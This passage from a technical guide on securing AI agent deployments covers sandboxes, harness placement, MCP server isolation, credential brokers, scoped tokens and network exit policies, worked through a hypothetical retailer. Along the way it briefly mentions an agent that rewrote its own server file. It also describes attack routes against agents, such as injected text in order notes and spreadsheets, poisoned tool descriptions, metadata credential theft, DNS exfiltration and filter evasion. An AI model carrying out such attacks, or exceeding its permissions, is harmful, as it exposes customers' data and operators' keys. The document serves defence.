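Tool results can carry an attack into the sandbox. Anthropic warns that they arrive as text and may contain commands, which is dangerous if the program runs that text as code. At the retailer, a marketplace seller's order note could carry such an attack without the model reading the note. The generated program should treat notes only as data, but the operator can't count on a model to write every program carefully, so the design has to remain safe even when the seller's code runs.

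In the connected sandbox, the customer's record enters the sandbox even if it never enters the model's context, so a customer's program can read it. Anthropic suggests replacing names and email addresses with placeholders before data reaches the model, and restoring the real values when the data goes to another tool. If the harness replaces the names and addresses before it sends results to the sandbox, a customer's program also gets only the placeholders.

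### How many tokens the method saves

Published savings range from more than 99% to below zero. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives averages for complex research tasks. Alper, writing from outside both companies, compared ordinary MCP calls with code execution in an article for the research firm AIMultiple.

| Comparison | Tokens with ordinary calls | Tokens with code | Change |
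|---|---|---|---|
| Carey: definitions for the whole Cloudflare interface | 1,170,000 | About 1,000 | −99.9% |
| Anthropic: an agent with a very large set of tools | 150,000 | 2,000 | −98.7% |
| Alper: average input | 15,417 | 3,310 | −78.5% |
| Anthropic: complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 | −37% |
| Anthropic: benchmark with 75 project-management tools | – | – | −38% of billed input |

The two largest savings come mostly from not loading tool definitions, and both compare the method with an alternative that uses many tokens. The 1.17-million-token version of Cloudflare's server was too large for any leading model's context, so nobody would build it. The 37% and 38% reductions are better estimates of what an agent that already works would save.

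In Alper's test, every task succeeded with both methods. Code execution increased average output from 87 to 192 tokens and the time per task from 9.66 to 10.37 seconds. Model companies usually charge more for output than for input. If an output token costs five times as much, code execution cuts the average cost by 73%, from the equivalent of 15,852 input tokens to 4,270.

Anthropic also tested its method on simulated customer-service chats for airlines, shops and phone companies. The scores stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8% because each turn needed only one or two calls and the code added overhead. The retailer's chats closely resemble these, and the retailer has only four tools. A connected sandbox would probably cost it slightly more and expose more data, so the code-only sandbox suits it better.

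In an example from Anthropic, an agent checks 20 employees' travel spending against their budgets. Ordinary tool calls put more than 2,000 expense items, about 200 KB, into the model's context. A program can do the sums instead and return about 1 KB with the names of the people who overspent.

### Companies that have moved the harness

Anthropic first ran its hosted agent service in a shared environment and later split it up. It says it did this for reliability as well as security. With the shared environment, a session was lost if its container failed. Some customers also wanted Claude to work inside their private networks, but the harness was designed for everything it worked on to be in its own container, so those customers had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

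The harness now runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, by sending a name and some input and receiving text. If a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can ask for a new container. A separate log records each event, so a new harness can take over from a failed one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents this separation as a solution to slow starts, exposed credentials and lost runs.

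In April 2026, OpenAI built the same separation into its software for building agents. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises developers to assume that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials out of environments where generated code runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but recommends keeping approvals, billing and audit logs in infrastructure the operator trusts.

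Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) lists Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp as having released similar platforms within a few months. Rivet sells software for this arrangement, so its claim that the industry is adopting it warrants some caution. Accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI do support the claim.

Browser Use, which runs millions of web-browsing agents, moved in the opposite direction. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) explains that the company's harness originally ran on the same servers as its public interface and called a separate sandbox. Every software update killed the running agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the interface for everyone. Browser Use then put the whole agent in a sandbox and the keys in a control plane, a service outside the sandbox that makes every request to a model or file store on the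 agent's behalf.

This protects the keys about as well as a code-only sandbox does, but generated code can still access the harness code. Browser Use could instead have moved the harness to separate servers, which would also have stopped updates to the public interface from killing agents. Browser Use publishes an open-source browser agent, so it may have less to lose from exposing harness code than a company that keeps its agent private.

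Longer jobs can also lead a company to give its agent a fuller environment. *From tool-calling to true autonomy* (Damiba, 2026) describes how FurtherAI's assistant, which ran in the company's backend, handled short chats but broke down on longer jobs, so the company gave it a computer. An agent can have a full computer while its harness runs elsewhere, so longer jobs don't by themselves require putting the two in the same environment.

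### What separation costs

Each call to a separate sandbox crosses a network. Rivet estimates that this takes about 10 milliseconds per call when both machines are in the same data centre, although it doesn't describe how it measured this. The retailer's refund needs one such call, so no customer would notice the delay. An agent that made 500 small file changes, each in its own call, would be delayed by about five seconds, which is why Chase recommends keeping sandboxes open between calls and doing more work in each call.

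Separation made Anthropic's service respond sooner. The old design had to start a container before Claude could begin, even if the session never ran any code. After the change, the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%. The 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceeded, fell by more than 90%. These figures don't show whether whole tasks finish sooner.

An operator also has to store the agent's state in more than one place. OpenAI distinguishes the harness's record of the run, the information needed to reconnect to a live sandbox, and a snapshot of files for starting a new one. Some sandboxes keep very little between calls. Strands Agents, an agent framework, starts a new shell for each call, so a program has to save anything it will need later to a file.

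Luzzardi, in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, describes the extra work of running the harness outside the sandbox at Mendral, whose agent investigates software failures for engineering teams. A session can last for hours, so the harness has to save its progress after every turn to survive updates. The agent's notes used to be local files, but dozens of engineers share them and the sandbox is disposable, so Mendral moved them to a database. The harness now checks each file path the model uses, sending paths for notes to the database and all others to the sandbox.

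A command run inside the sandbox bypasses this check and looks for the notes on the sandbox's own disk. Luzzardi regards this as a flaw in the design, because the agent may fail to find something it needs. It doesn't expose the notes, since they aren't stored there. The greater drawback is that ready-made harnesses such as Claude Code are designed to work with local files, so Mendral has to adapt its own harness each time a useful new feature appears.

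Moving the harness out of the sandbox made debugging easier in some respects. In Anthropic's original design, a harness bug, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line in a container that often held a user's data. With the harness outside, the operator can record the failure even if the sandbox is gone, and a program in the sandbox can't alter the log. However, engineers now have to follow a request through several services, and Browser Use has to deploy three services instead of one.

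Running costs can fall because the sandbox doesn't have to run all the time. Mendral suspends its sandboxes whenever the agent is thinking or waiting. They resume in 25 milliseconds, while a new one takes seconds to start. Rivet says a waiting harness uses a few megabytes of memory. Neither company publishes before-and-after bills, so the net saving is uncertain. For a small team, engineering time may matter more. Rivet's simplest example of a separate harness takes about 90 lines of code, but a production version also has to prevent two servers from running the same conversation and let users cancel a request.

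### Isolating MCP servers from one another

Moving the MCP servers out of the sandbox protects them from generated code but not from each other. Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs with all the rights of the application that starts them. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler et al., 2025) used language models to list the permissions that 296 popular servers need. About 83% needed to send data over the network, 80% to read environment variables and 74% to read files. A malicious server with the first two permissions could read another program's key from a shared environment and send it over the network.

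AgentBound runs each server in its own container. The server starts with no permissions, and a short file called a manifest lists the kinds of access it needs. The user then approves specific folders, variables and internet addresses. AgentBound can make a folder read-only, and it requires no change to the server's code.

The researchers wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, the theft succeeded. When they blocked only the server's network access, it could read the key but not send it. When they also blocked access to the key's folder, the server couldn't read the key. AgentBound also stopped two servers that secretly sent requests to a different address from the one they claimed to use.

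AgentBound couldn't stop a clock server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server's tool, because the clock server itself did nothing forbidden. It also missed a flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a database query, because the server was allowed to use that database. Containers limit what a server's own code can reach, but they don't stop its text from influencing the model's other calls.

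The containers added only 89 to 433 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than one millisecond to an average operation after that. Writing the manifests takes more effort, though a model can prepare a draft. Developers accepted 17 of the 21 drafts on which they gave a clear verdict. In a comparison with 48 handwritten manifests, 23 of the 29 errors were missing permissions. A missing permission usually makes the server fail visibly, which is safer than giving it too much access.

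Although the retailer wrote its own MCP server, it could still split the server in two, with one part looking up orders and customers and the other issuing refunds. A flaw in the order search would no longer expose the payment key. The retailer would have to run and update a second service, which seems worthwhile to protect a key that can move money.

### Building a sandbox with little in it

Even a code-only sandbox can leak one customer's files to the next if both use it. LangChain warns that files and installed packages build up in sandboxes shared between conversations, and recommends expiry times or regular resets to a clean copy. A separate sandbox for each user and task protects confidentiality better, because a reset between customers might fail or come too late.

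In *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Cundric describes Browser Use's later version of this. Each session gets its own small virtual machine and 1 GB of storage that no other session can access. The machine stops after 15 minutes without activity and runs for at most eight hours. The session token arrives with each request instead of staying in the machine's settings. The stored files remain until the session has been idle for 14 days, because rebuilding them takes a lot of work. The retailer has nothing worth keeping after a refund, so it can delete everything when the chat ends.

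Hosted sandboxes need the same care. Anthropic creates a new container for each request unless the harness supplies the identifier of an old one, which can be restored for up to 30 days. The retailer's harness should tie each identifier to one chat and never reuse it for another customer.

The account that runs generated code inside the sandbox needs write access to only one temporary folder, and everything else can be read-only. This restriction would have stopped the agent that rewrote its own server file for Brandel. But generated code can still read a read-only system prompt, so the operator has to keep confidential files out of the sandbox altogether.

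The safest way to build the sandbox's image, the packaged disk from which it starts, is to add named files to a very small base. Copying a whole project and deleting the sensitive parts is riskier, because container images consist of layers and a file deleted in one layer can remain in an earlier one. Programs in the running sandbox normally can't see the deleted file, but anyone who obtains the image can recover it. Engineers can avoid this by compiling programs in one image and copying only the finished files into another.

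OpenAI's software uses a manifest to list the files, storage and environment variables that a new sandbox receives, so engineers have a single list to review. The list may not match the contents of a sandbox that the harness reuses or restores from a snapshot, because earlier work could have changed them.

Browser Use has to do more, because its harness code is in the image. It compiles the Python source into bytecode, a form meant for machines, and deletes the originals. The harness loads the bytecode with administrator rights, then switches to a restricted account before the agent starts work. It also deletes its three environment variables after reading them, though the session token stays in its memory. Freely available tools can turn Python bytecode back into fairly readable code, so the main protection is that the restricted account can't open the files.

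The retailer can avoid this work, because nothing on its engineers' shortened list is harness code.

### Agents on customers' own machines

Some agents have to run on a computer that the operator doesn't control. Suppose the retailer offers its marketplace sellers a desktop agent that reads their stock spreadsheets and updates their listings. Each seller has code access from the start because they own the computer, so they can open the agent's files, inspect its memory and record what it sends. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the program handles the text unencrypted on the seller's machine.

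A local sandbox is still useful for protecting the seller's other files from the agent, but it can't protect the retailer's code from the seller. Obfuscation didn't keep Manus's code confidential, and withdrawing the release didn't keep Claude Code's confidential, so the retailer should write everything it ships as if for publication.

The retailer can keep the rest, including the harness, on its servers by shipping a thin client, a small program that displays the chat, reads the spreadsheets the seller selects and carries out actions on the computer. Browser Use's control plane shows how this could work. The agent's machine sends only the new messages, and the control plane adds the rest of the conversation before calling the model. If the retailer's server also adds the system prompt at that point, a seller who records the traffic won't see it. The seller can still try to get the model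 to recite it, as with any other agent.

The server has to assume that a seller may have changed the client. If the client reports that a person approved an action, that shows only that someone sent the report. The server must itself check that the seller owns the listing and that the new price is allowed. Each seller needs a separate token that opens only that seller's account, because a key shared by all copies of the program would be available to every seller.

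A thin client needs a connection and sends parts of the customer's files to the operator, so it doesn't suit everyone. A customer who wants the files to stay on their own computer may require a local harness, possibly with a local model. The operator then has to ship the system prompt and tool definitions too. It can keep the prompt and definitions general and leave the valuable rules in a service that the agent calls, or accept that customers will be able to read them.

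### Choosing an arrangement

An operator may need several of these options for one agent, such as a code-only sandbox for calculations and separate containers for MCP servers that other companies wrote.

| Situation | What runs where | What a program with code access can read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs only a few fixed calculations | Server code does them; no sandbox | There is no sandbox to run a program in | Engineers must write each calculation |
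| Varied calculations and few tools, as at the retailer | Code-only sandbox; harness and MCP servers outside | The current program and its data | About 10 ms per call, and a separate service to run |
| Dozens of tools, or large results to filter | Connected sandbox; only the model may call tools that move money or change records | Stubs, and everything the permitted calls return | Complete server checks; about 8% more for short, simple tasks |
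| A ready-made harness that needs local files | Harness and code together, with one environment per session; keys and business tools in a separate service | Harness code, session token, and any prompt or definitions stored there | An extra network step and a carefully stripped image |
| A prototype | Shared environment with invented data and test keys | Everything | Rebuilding before launch |
| MCP servers from other developers | A separate container for each server, outside the sandbox | Nothing belonging to the servers | Up to about 0.4 seconds at startup, and a manifest for each server |
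| An agent on a customer's machine | Thin client there; harness and business tools on the operator's servers | Everything the operator ships | A constant connection, and checks on every request |

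## Limiting credentials, permissions and network exits

The code-only sandbox needs no keys to business systems, but the retailer's MCP server does. Many agents also run programs that have to connect directly to a database or an outside service. The operator of such an agent has to decide which keys those programs can use, what each key gives access to, and where the programs can send the data they read.

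### How keys reach a sandbox

The retailer's engineers found their leftover database key in an environment variable, but keys can also be in files, such as saved cloud logins. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs MCP servers that run locally alongside the client to take their credentials from the environment. This is convenient on an employee's laptop but risky in a sandbox that also runs generated code.

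A cloud metadata service is easier to overlook, because a search of the sandbox's files won't find the keys it provides. The operator gives the machine a role, which is a named set of permissions in the cloud account. Programs on the machine can then request temporary keys for that role from the service, at a network address that only they can reach. The keys expire, but a program that is still running can request new ones.

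Code in the sandbox can use any of these keys because most services accept requests from anyone who presents a valid one. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them. In an example from Obot's *MCP Token Security*, an attacker takes a token for HubSpot, a customer-records service, from a compromised MCP client. The attacker can then use it directly with HubSpot, so the requests don't appear in the operator's MCP logs.

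### A credential broker, step by step

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds the key to an approved request, so code in the sandbox never holds the key. Cloudflare's supervising program and Browser Use's control plane both work this way.

Suppose the retailer starts selling to interior designers, who place hundreds of orders a year. It moves their chats to a connected sandbox, so that a generated program can read a designer's order history and add up the refunds. The request goes through these steps:

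1. The program asks the broker for the designer's orders from March. The request contains no business key, only the session token that the harness gave the sandbox.
2. The broker looks up the session to find out which customer signed in and whether the chat is still open.
3. It checks the destination. The order service is on its list, and it refuses any other address, including one that the order service redirects it to.
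4. It checks the action. This session may read orders but may not change them or issue refunds.
5. It checks the user. If the request names a different customer from the one who signed in, the broker refuses it.
6. It adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
7. It filters the reply, removing fraud notes, supplier prices and any error message that repeats the key.
8. It logs the request and returns the filtered reply to the program.

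The session token is also a credential, and a program in the sandbox may be able to read it. But only the broker accepts the token, and the retailer can configure the broker to reject it when it is sent from outside that sandbox.

The broker has to read a request before checking it or adding a key. The program can send the request to the broker's address, as in the example. If the program can only send requests to the real service's address, the sandbox has to trust a certificate that lets the broker decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again.

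Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, includes a gateway that can do much of this work. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), customers can add their own functions to inspect requests and replies. Since November 2026, these functions have also been able to remove sensitive data from a reply while it is still arriving.

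A broker does not stop an attacker from misusing permitted requests during the session. A malicious package running in the designer's sandbox can read the designer's whole order history through the broker, and could also request refunds if the broker permitted them. The broker can check what each request does but not whether the designer wanted it, because the designer's own program could have sent the same request.

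Request limits help mainly against bulk copying. Most wouldn't catch a program that copies a history of 400 orders, because at 50 orders per reply it needs only eight requests. The retailer also has to find out what happens when a limit fails. The rate limits that AWS added to its gateway in August 2026 let a request through if the check fails, so that a fault doesn't interrupt customers' traffic. That is reasonable for sharing capacity fairly, but the operator shouldn't rely on such a limit to cap refunds.

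A broker also gathers many keys in one place, so the operator should not run generated code there. Some designs keep the most important key outside the broker. Since July 2026, AWS's identity service has been able to authenticate itself with a digital signature made by a separate key-management service. The private key never leaves the key-management service, which records each use.

### Tokens for one user, one service and one task

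The key that the broker adds can itself be narrow. After the designer signs in, the harness can send proof of the sign-in to an authorization server, which issues a token for this chat only. AWS added an exchange of this kind to AgentCore in April 2026. The contents of the retailer's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "C-104233",
  "aud": "order-service",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "task": "chat-58213",
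  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The `sub` value names the customer, `aud` (for audience) names the only service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permitted actions. The retailer adds `task` to tie the token to one chat. The last two values are the issue and expiry times, which are 900 seconds (15 minutes) apart. The authorization server signs the token, so the order service can detect any change to it.

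The order service has to check all of these values. A token that names one customer gives no protection if the service checks only its signature and returns any record the program requests.

The protection from short token lifetimes also depends on where the operator keeps the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program can exchange for new access tokens. If the refresh token is in the sandbox with the 15-minute access token, an attacker there can keep renewing access. The harness or broker should therefore hold the refresh token.

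### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification dates from July 28, 2026. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes it as a tightening that followed earlier failures. In some of these, a server accepted tokens meant for another service. In others, an attacker got a trusted server to use its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. The main rules for tokens are:

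| Subject | Strength | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization as a whole | Optional | Servers reached over the web should follow the specification if they use authorization |
| Intended server | Must | The client names the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server rejects tokens meant for anyone else |
| Other services | Must not | An MCP server never passes the client's token on to another service |
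| Sending the token | Must | The client puts the token in the header of every request and never in the web address |
| Permissions | Should | The client requests only the scopes it needs |
| Lifetime | Should | The authorization server issues short-lived tokens |
| Renewal | Must | The authorization server keeps replacing the refresh tokens of clients that can't protect a secret, such as desktop programs |

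The ban on forwarding tokens stops callers from bypassing the MCP server's checks. If the retailer's server forwarded the customer's token to the payment service, that service would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server. Anyone who obtained one could then call the payment service directly and skip the refund checks. The MCP server must instead use a separate token or key for the payment service.

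A server can follow these rules and still be too permissive. The specification doesn't define how long a "short-lived" token can last or require each token to be limited to one task. Clients must always request tokens restricted to one server, but the restriction works only if the authorization server supports it.

Permissions can accumulate during a long task. When a client lacks a scope, it can request a new token, and under the specification it should request the earlier scopes along with the missing one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this suits long-running agents that need more privileges as they learn more, but the last token in a session may therefore be the most powerful. The retailer could avoid this by using separate tokens for reading orders and for refunds.

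*MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* also points out that a scope can permit refunds in general, but the operator still needs separate rules to decide whether a particular refund should go through.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

The retailer's MCP server currently opens the customer database with one shared key that can read all 200,000 customer records. Engineers replace the key every 90 days. They compare it with a token that opens one customer's record for 15 minutes, and also consider changing only the lifetime or only the number of records. They estimate exposure roughly by multiplying the number of records by the number of minutes the credential works, which is 129,600 for the 90-day key.

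| Credential | Records it opens | How long it works | Records × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current shared key | 200,000 | 90 days | 25.92 billion |
| Shared key with a short life | 200,000 | 15 minutes | 3 million |
| One customer's token with a long life | 1 | 90 days | 129,600 |
| One customer's token with a short life | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 |

The factor of about 1.7 billion between the first and last rows exaggerates the benefit of a short lifetime. A program that reads 1,000 records a second can copy all 200,000 in 200 seconds, so cutting the shared key's life to 15 minutes would still leave time to copy the database four times. Limiting the token to one customer reduces the loss much more than shortening its life.

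The token's short lifetime mainly protects data created after the token is stolen. A thief with a 90-day token for one customer could see that person's new orders and address changes for three months.

A malicious customer gains almost nothing from the narrow token, because it opens a record that the customer can already see. A marketplace seller who has planted text in an order note gains more, but still gets only the record of the customer whose chat loads the note.

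A compromised package could collect a new token in every chat. If the retailer has 500 chats a day, each with a different customer, the package could read up to 45,000 records in 90 days. That is a serious loss, but it takes months instead of minutes, so the retailer has a better chance of noticing.

For this protection to also cover a break-in at the MCP server, the retailer has to remove the shared key from that server. If the server checks each customer's token but opens the database with the shared key, an attacker who controls the server can ignore the tokens. A separate records service should hold the database key and return only the record that the token names.

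### Readable keys in AgentCore

AgentCore, which also supplies Browser Use's separate virtual machines, shows how a key, a broad role and a small network exit can combine. Its Runtime hosts the customer's agent, and its Code Interpreter is a sandbox for running code that agents write. Customers can give either one an execution role that lets it, for example, read files in Amazon's S3 storage service.

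AWS originally described the Code Interpreter's "sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". A customer could reasonably conclude that a program that read the role's keys couldn't send them anywhere. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that customers often attached powerful roles to sandboxes because they trusted this description.

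In an April 2026 report, Unit 42 described how code in the sandbox could read the role's credentials from the metadata service with a single plain web request. This was more dangerous in the Runtime, where outsiders aren't supposed to run code at all. If the customer's agent had a flaw that let an attacker choose which address it fetched, the attacker could make it fetch the credentials.

The credentials also worked outside the sandbox, so blocking the sandbox's network access didn't stop someone from using them elsewhere. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes a test in which the sandbox couldn't reach AWS's identity service. The researcher had the sandbox print its credentials as ordinary output, then used them on another computer to reach the service.

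An AWS filter rejected code containing the metadata service's address or path, but the researcher got past it by splitting the text into pieces. Such filters rarely work, because a program can build the blocked text when it runs, after the filter has checked the code.

### Data in DNS lookups

The sandbox mode also had a network exit through DNS, the system that turns a name such as a company's web address into the numeric address of a computer. If the local DNS server has no record of a name, it sends the query on to a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have a program look up a name in that domain that begins with stolen data, then read the data in the domain's DNS logs. The numeric address in the response can carry instructions back to the program.

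The sandbox's metadata contained an internal address for uploading logs to S3, which suggested to Unit 42's researchers that the sandbox had to look up at least some domain names. They then tried names unrelated to AWS. The lookups worked even though the sandbox couldn't connect to those sites, and the researchers used lookups to send a test secret to their own DNS server.

The security company BeyondTrust had reported the same exit to AWS in September 2025. Its *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a demonstration in which text planted in a spreadsheet led the agent to write a program that took commands through DNS. The researchers used the program to copy invented customer data and keys out of S3. This required both the DNS exit and a sandbox role that could read those files.

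The demonstration put up to 60 encoded characters, or 45 bytes of data, in each lookup. At that rate, copying the retailer's 359-character system prompt would take eight lookups, while copying a 5 MB file of orders would take more than 110,000. An alarm for unusual numbers of lookups could catch someone copying the file but would probably miss someone copying the prompt.

AWS deployed a fix on November 1, 2025, but later withdrew it because of "other factors". On December 23, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. It rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. In its public statement, AWS said that the service was operating as expected and that sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3. For complete isolation, it recommended VPC mode, which connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer controls.

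BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and reports that AWS closed the exit on April 15. When Gebala, a cloud engineer, tested the service on April 26, sandbox mode no longer resolved outside domain names and could connect only to S3 (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Gebala believes AWS made the change before Unit 42 published on April 7. BeyondTrust's date seems more reliable, because the company worked with AWS on the disclosure and Gebala tested only after both dates.

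In Gebala's test of VPC mode, the private network had no route to the internet, but Amazon's standard DNS server still resolved outside names for it. A customer who had followed AWS's advice without also setting up a DNS filter would have had a network exit that sandbox mode no longer had.

### Default roles and other agents' source code

Unit 42's second report examined a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and automatically creates a role for it. According to Unit 42, the default role's permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the customer's account. An attacker who controlled one agent could read or alter other agents' stored conversations, run code in their sandboxes and start those agents.

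The role also allowed a program in the sandbox to download any container image in the account. An agent's image usually contains its source code, and sometimes its system prompt and configuration, so the code could leak even if the operator kept all of it out of the sandbox.

An attacker also needed an agent's memory identifier to read its stored conversations. The researchers found one in a configuration file inside a downloaded image. The identifier was hard to guess, but that protected the conversations only while outsiders couldn't read the image.

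BeyondTrust found that the toolkit's role could also read every S3 bucket and every password in AWS's secrets store, and that some published examples used the same role for the Code Interpreter. In those examples, a program in the sandbox would have had all these permissions. The mistake is easy to make partly because AgentCore's sandbox, Runtime and gateway can all use the same role, although the gateway may need passwords and the sandbox doesn't.

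AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. A developer who builds a prototype with the toolkit still has to remember to replace the role before launch.

### What AWS changed and what customers still have to do

On February 14, 2026, AWS made a newer version of the metadata service the default for new agents. In this version, a program must request a session token before it can read metadata, and attackers usually can't send that type of request through simple address-fetching flaws. The change protects the Runtime against those flaws, but not against code running inside it, which can request the token and then the metadata.

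BeyondTrust later confirmed this in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, reading credentials through the newer version in the Runtime, the Code Interpreter, AgentCore's browser and its ready-made harness. The tests started with someone who already had certain permissions in the AWS customer's account, which a shopper in the retailer's chat wouldn't have. But a program running in the Code Interpreter can read the credentials regardless of who started it.

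AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, whatever the network mode. AWS considers this expected behaviour, so the customer has to control what those credentials can do.

| Problem | AWS's response | Customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Code can read the role's credentials | A warning in the documentation | Give the sandbox no role if it needs no AWS services; otherwise allow only the necessary actions and files |
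| The old metadata service answers a single plain request | New agents use only the newer version | Turn off the old version on older agents, and check the browser and Code Interpreter, which may accept both |
| DNS lookups carry data out of sandbox mode | Closed in April 2026 | Test the exit, and add a DNS filter in VPC mode |
| Default roles cover the whole account | A warning not to use them in production | Write a separate role for each agent |
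| Standard logs omit most activity in the sandbox | Optional logging | Turn it on, and restrict who can read it |

Removing an unnecessary role from a Code Interpreter is the most effective of these measures, because an interpreter without a role has no role credentials to leak. The Runtime needs a role, but since October 2026 a single role on the newest version of the platform can restrict each session to its own data.

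Customers need to handle the optional logs carefully. AWS doesn't record the code that someone runs in a Code Interpreter unless these logs are turned on. But the logs include the program's output, which in BeyondTrust's test contained the stolen credentials. Anyone allowed to read the log could have used the credentials until they expired.

Gebala found that AWS's built-in Code Interpreter sandbox appeared on the management website but not in the list that programs can retrieve, so an automated inventory could miss an agent that used it.

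Customers also have to update AWS's programming library. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that installs Python packages in the sandbox. The function checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden text. A month later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) described another flaw in the same function, affecting versions before 1.18.1. A signed-in user could run commands in the sandbox by supplying a specially written package name. An operator who let users choose packages but not run programs could have unknowingly let them run code.

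### A policy for network exits

An exit policy should block everything by default and list the few routes that the agent needs. Engineers need to include routes that don't look like internet access, such as name lookups, file storage and tools that send messages. The retailer writes this policy for the designers' connected sandbox:

| Exit | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connections | Block all, including connections to numeric addresses | A program doesn't need a name to reach a server |
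| DNS | Resolve only the broker's name, and block access to other DNS servers | Lookups can carry data |
| Business services | Allow only through the broker | Direct calls would skip its checks |
| File storage | Allow only this session's folder in the retailer's account | An attacker may have an account with the same provider |
| Metadata service | Block it; if the provider doesn't allow that, attach no role | It gives out keys |
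| Package downloads | Install packages when building the image | A download request can carry data, and the package may be malicious |
| Incoming connections | Block | An open port can give an outsider control |
| Tools that send text to other people | Let the server choose the recipient and limit the text | A message can carry data |

The rule for file storage addresses the problem seen in the Claude Cowork case, in which an attacker used their own account at a permitted address. Gebala suggested that a program in AgentCore's sandbox mode might similarly copy data to an attacker's S3 bucket if the sandbox's role allowed it, but did not test this. The operator should also check whether the program could use S3 credentials supplied by the attacker.

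A DNS filter is easy to check and inexpensive, with AWS charging $0.60 per million lookups for the basic version. Gebala added a filter to the private network, set it to allow only Amazon's own domain names, and ran the same program again. Amazon's services still worked, but the outside name no longer resolved.

Engineers should keep the allowed domain names as specific as possible. An entry that covers every name under a shared hosting provider's domain may include names that customers control, and an attacker can become a customer. Programs in the designers' sandbox need to look up only the broker, so the retailer can raise an alarm when a program tries to resolve any other name.

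The last row of the policy covers the marketplace seller whose planted note asks the agent to send back a customer's data. If the agent can message sellers about damaged goods, the connection and the recipient would be legitimate. The server can prevent the leak by building the message from a fixed template and letting the agent choose only the order and the type of damage.

### Attackers who can read the replies

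Network controls are most useful against attackers who can't see the chat, such as the seller or the author of a malicious package. These attackers need a way to get data out of the sandbox, and the policy blocks most of the routes they could use.

A malicious customer can get data out through the chat without a network exit. Lupin & Holmes got 579 MB out of Gemini's isolated sandbox as printed output, and Sonrai's researcher received AWS credentials the same way. The retailer can't close this route completely, because the sandbox has to return the result of the calculation.

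It can make the route much narrower when the answer has a predictable form. For the broken mugs, the harness needs only an amount between $0.00 and the $80.00 that the customer paid. It can reject any other output, including extra text and error messages, before the output reaches the model. There are 8,001 possible amounts in whole cents, so each run can reveal at most

log₂(8,001) ≈ 13 bits

of information. A customer who controlled the program and saw every result would need at least 222 runs to extract the retailer's system prompt of 359 characters, at 8 bits per character. The retailer could easily limit a chat to five runs.

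A customer could extract a random 128-bit key in only ten runs, spread over two chats. The designers' programs would leak it faster, because they return tables and explanations that the harness can't restrict to a single number. The output check is a useful extra protection for the refund tool, but leaving a key in the sandbox is still unsafe.

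## Putting business rules in the backend instead of the prompt

A broker and narrow tokens limit which records the retailer's programs can open, but the refund tool still takes a customer number and an amount from the model. Anyone who can influence the model can influence both values. Hiding the tool definition wouldn't protect these values for long, because customers can get the model to describe its tools.

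The engineers therefore want a tool definition that is safe to disclose. They imagine a customer who has read it and can make the model call the tool with any values. The definition is safe to disclose if that customer still can't get money or data they aren't entitled to.

### Redesigning the refund tool

The current definition requires the model to fill in four parameters:

```json
{
  "customer_number": { "type": "string", "description": "C- followed by six digits" },
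  "order_number": { "type": "string", "description": "Eight digits, from find_order" },
  "amount_usd": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount to refund, in US dollars" },
  "reason": { "type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item", "other"] }
}
```

They begin with `customer_number`, the same kind of parameter that let Brandel read another user's messages. The token from the customer's sign-in already contains the number, so the server can read it there and the tool doesn't need the parameter. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes a ready-made version, which fills in a query's user number from the login token. Without the parameter, staff can no longer use the tool on a customer's behalf, so they need a separate one.

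Other parameters can widen access in the same way, such as a switch that includes all customers or a field that marks a request as approved. The refund tool has neither, but `amount_usd` lets the model set the refund amount. The engineers replace it with the item's number in the order. The server has the prices and the voucher on file, so it can calculate the $32 refund for the broken mugs.

Engineers now have to maintain that calculation, including how it handles every kind of voucher. The agent can no longer offer $10 off a scratched lamp and has to pass such cases to staff. The retailer keeps the Python tool for other questions, such as how much curtain fabric a window needs.

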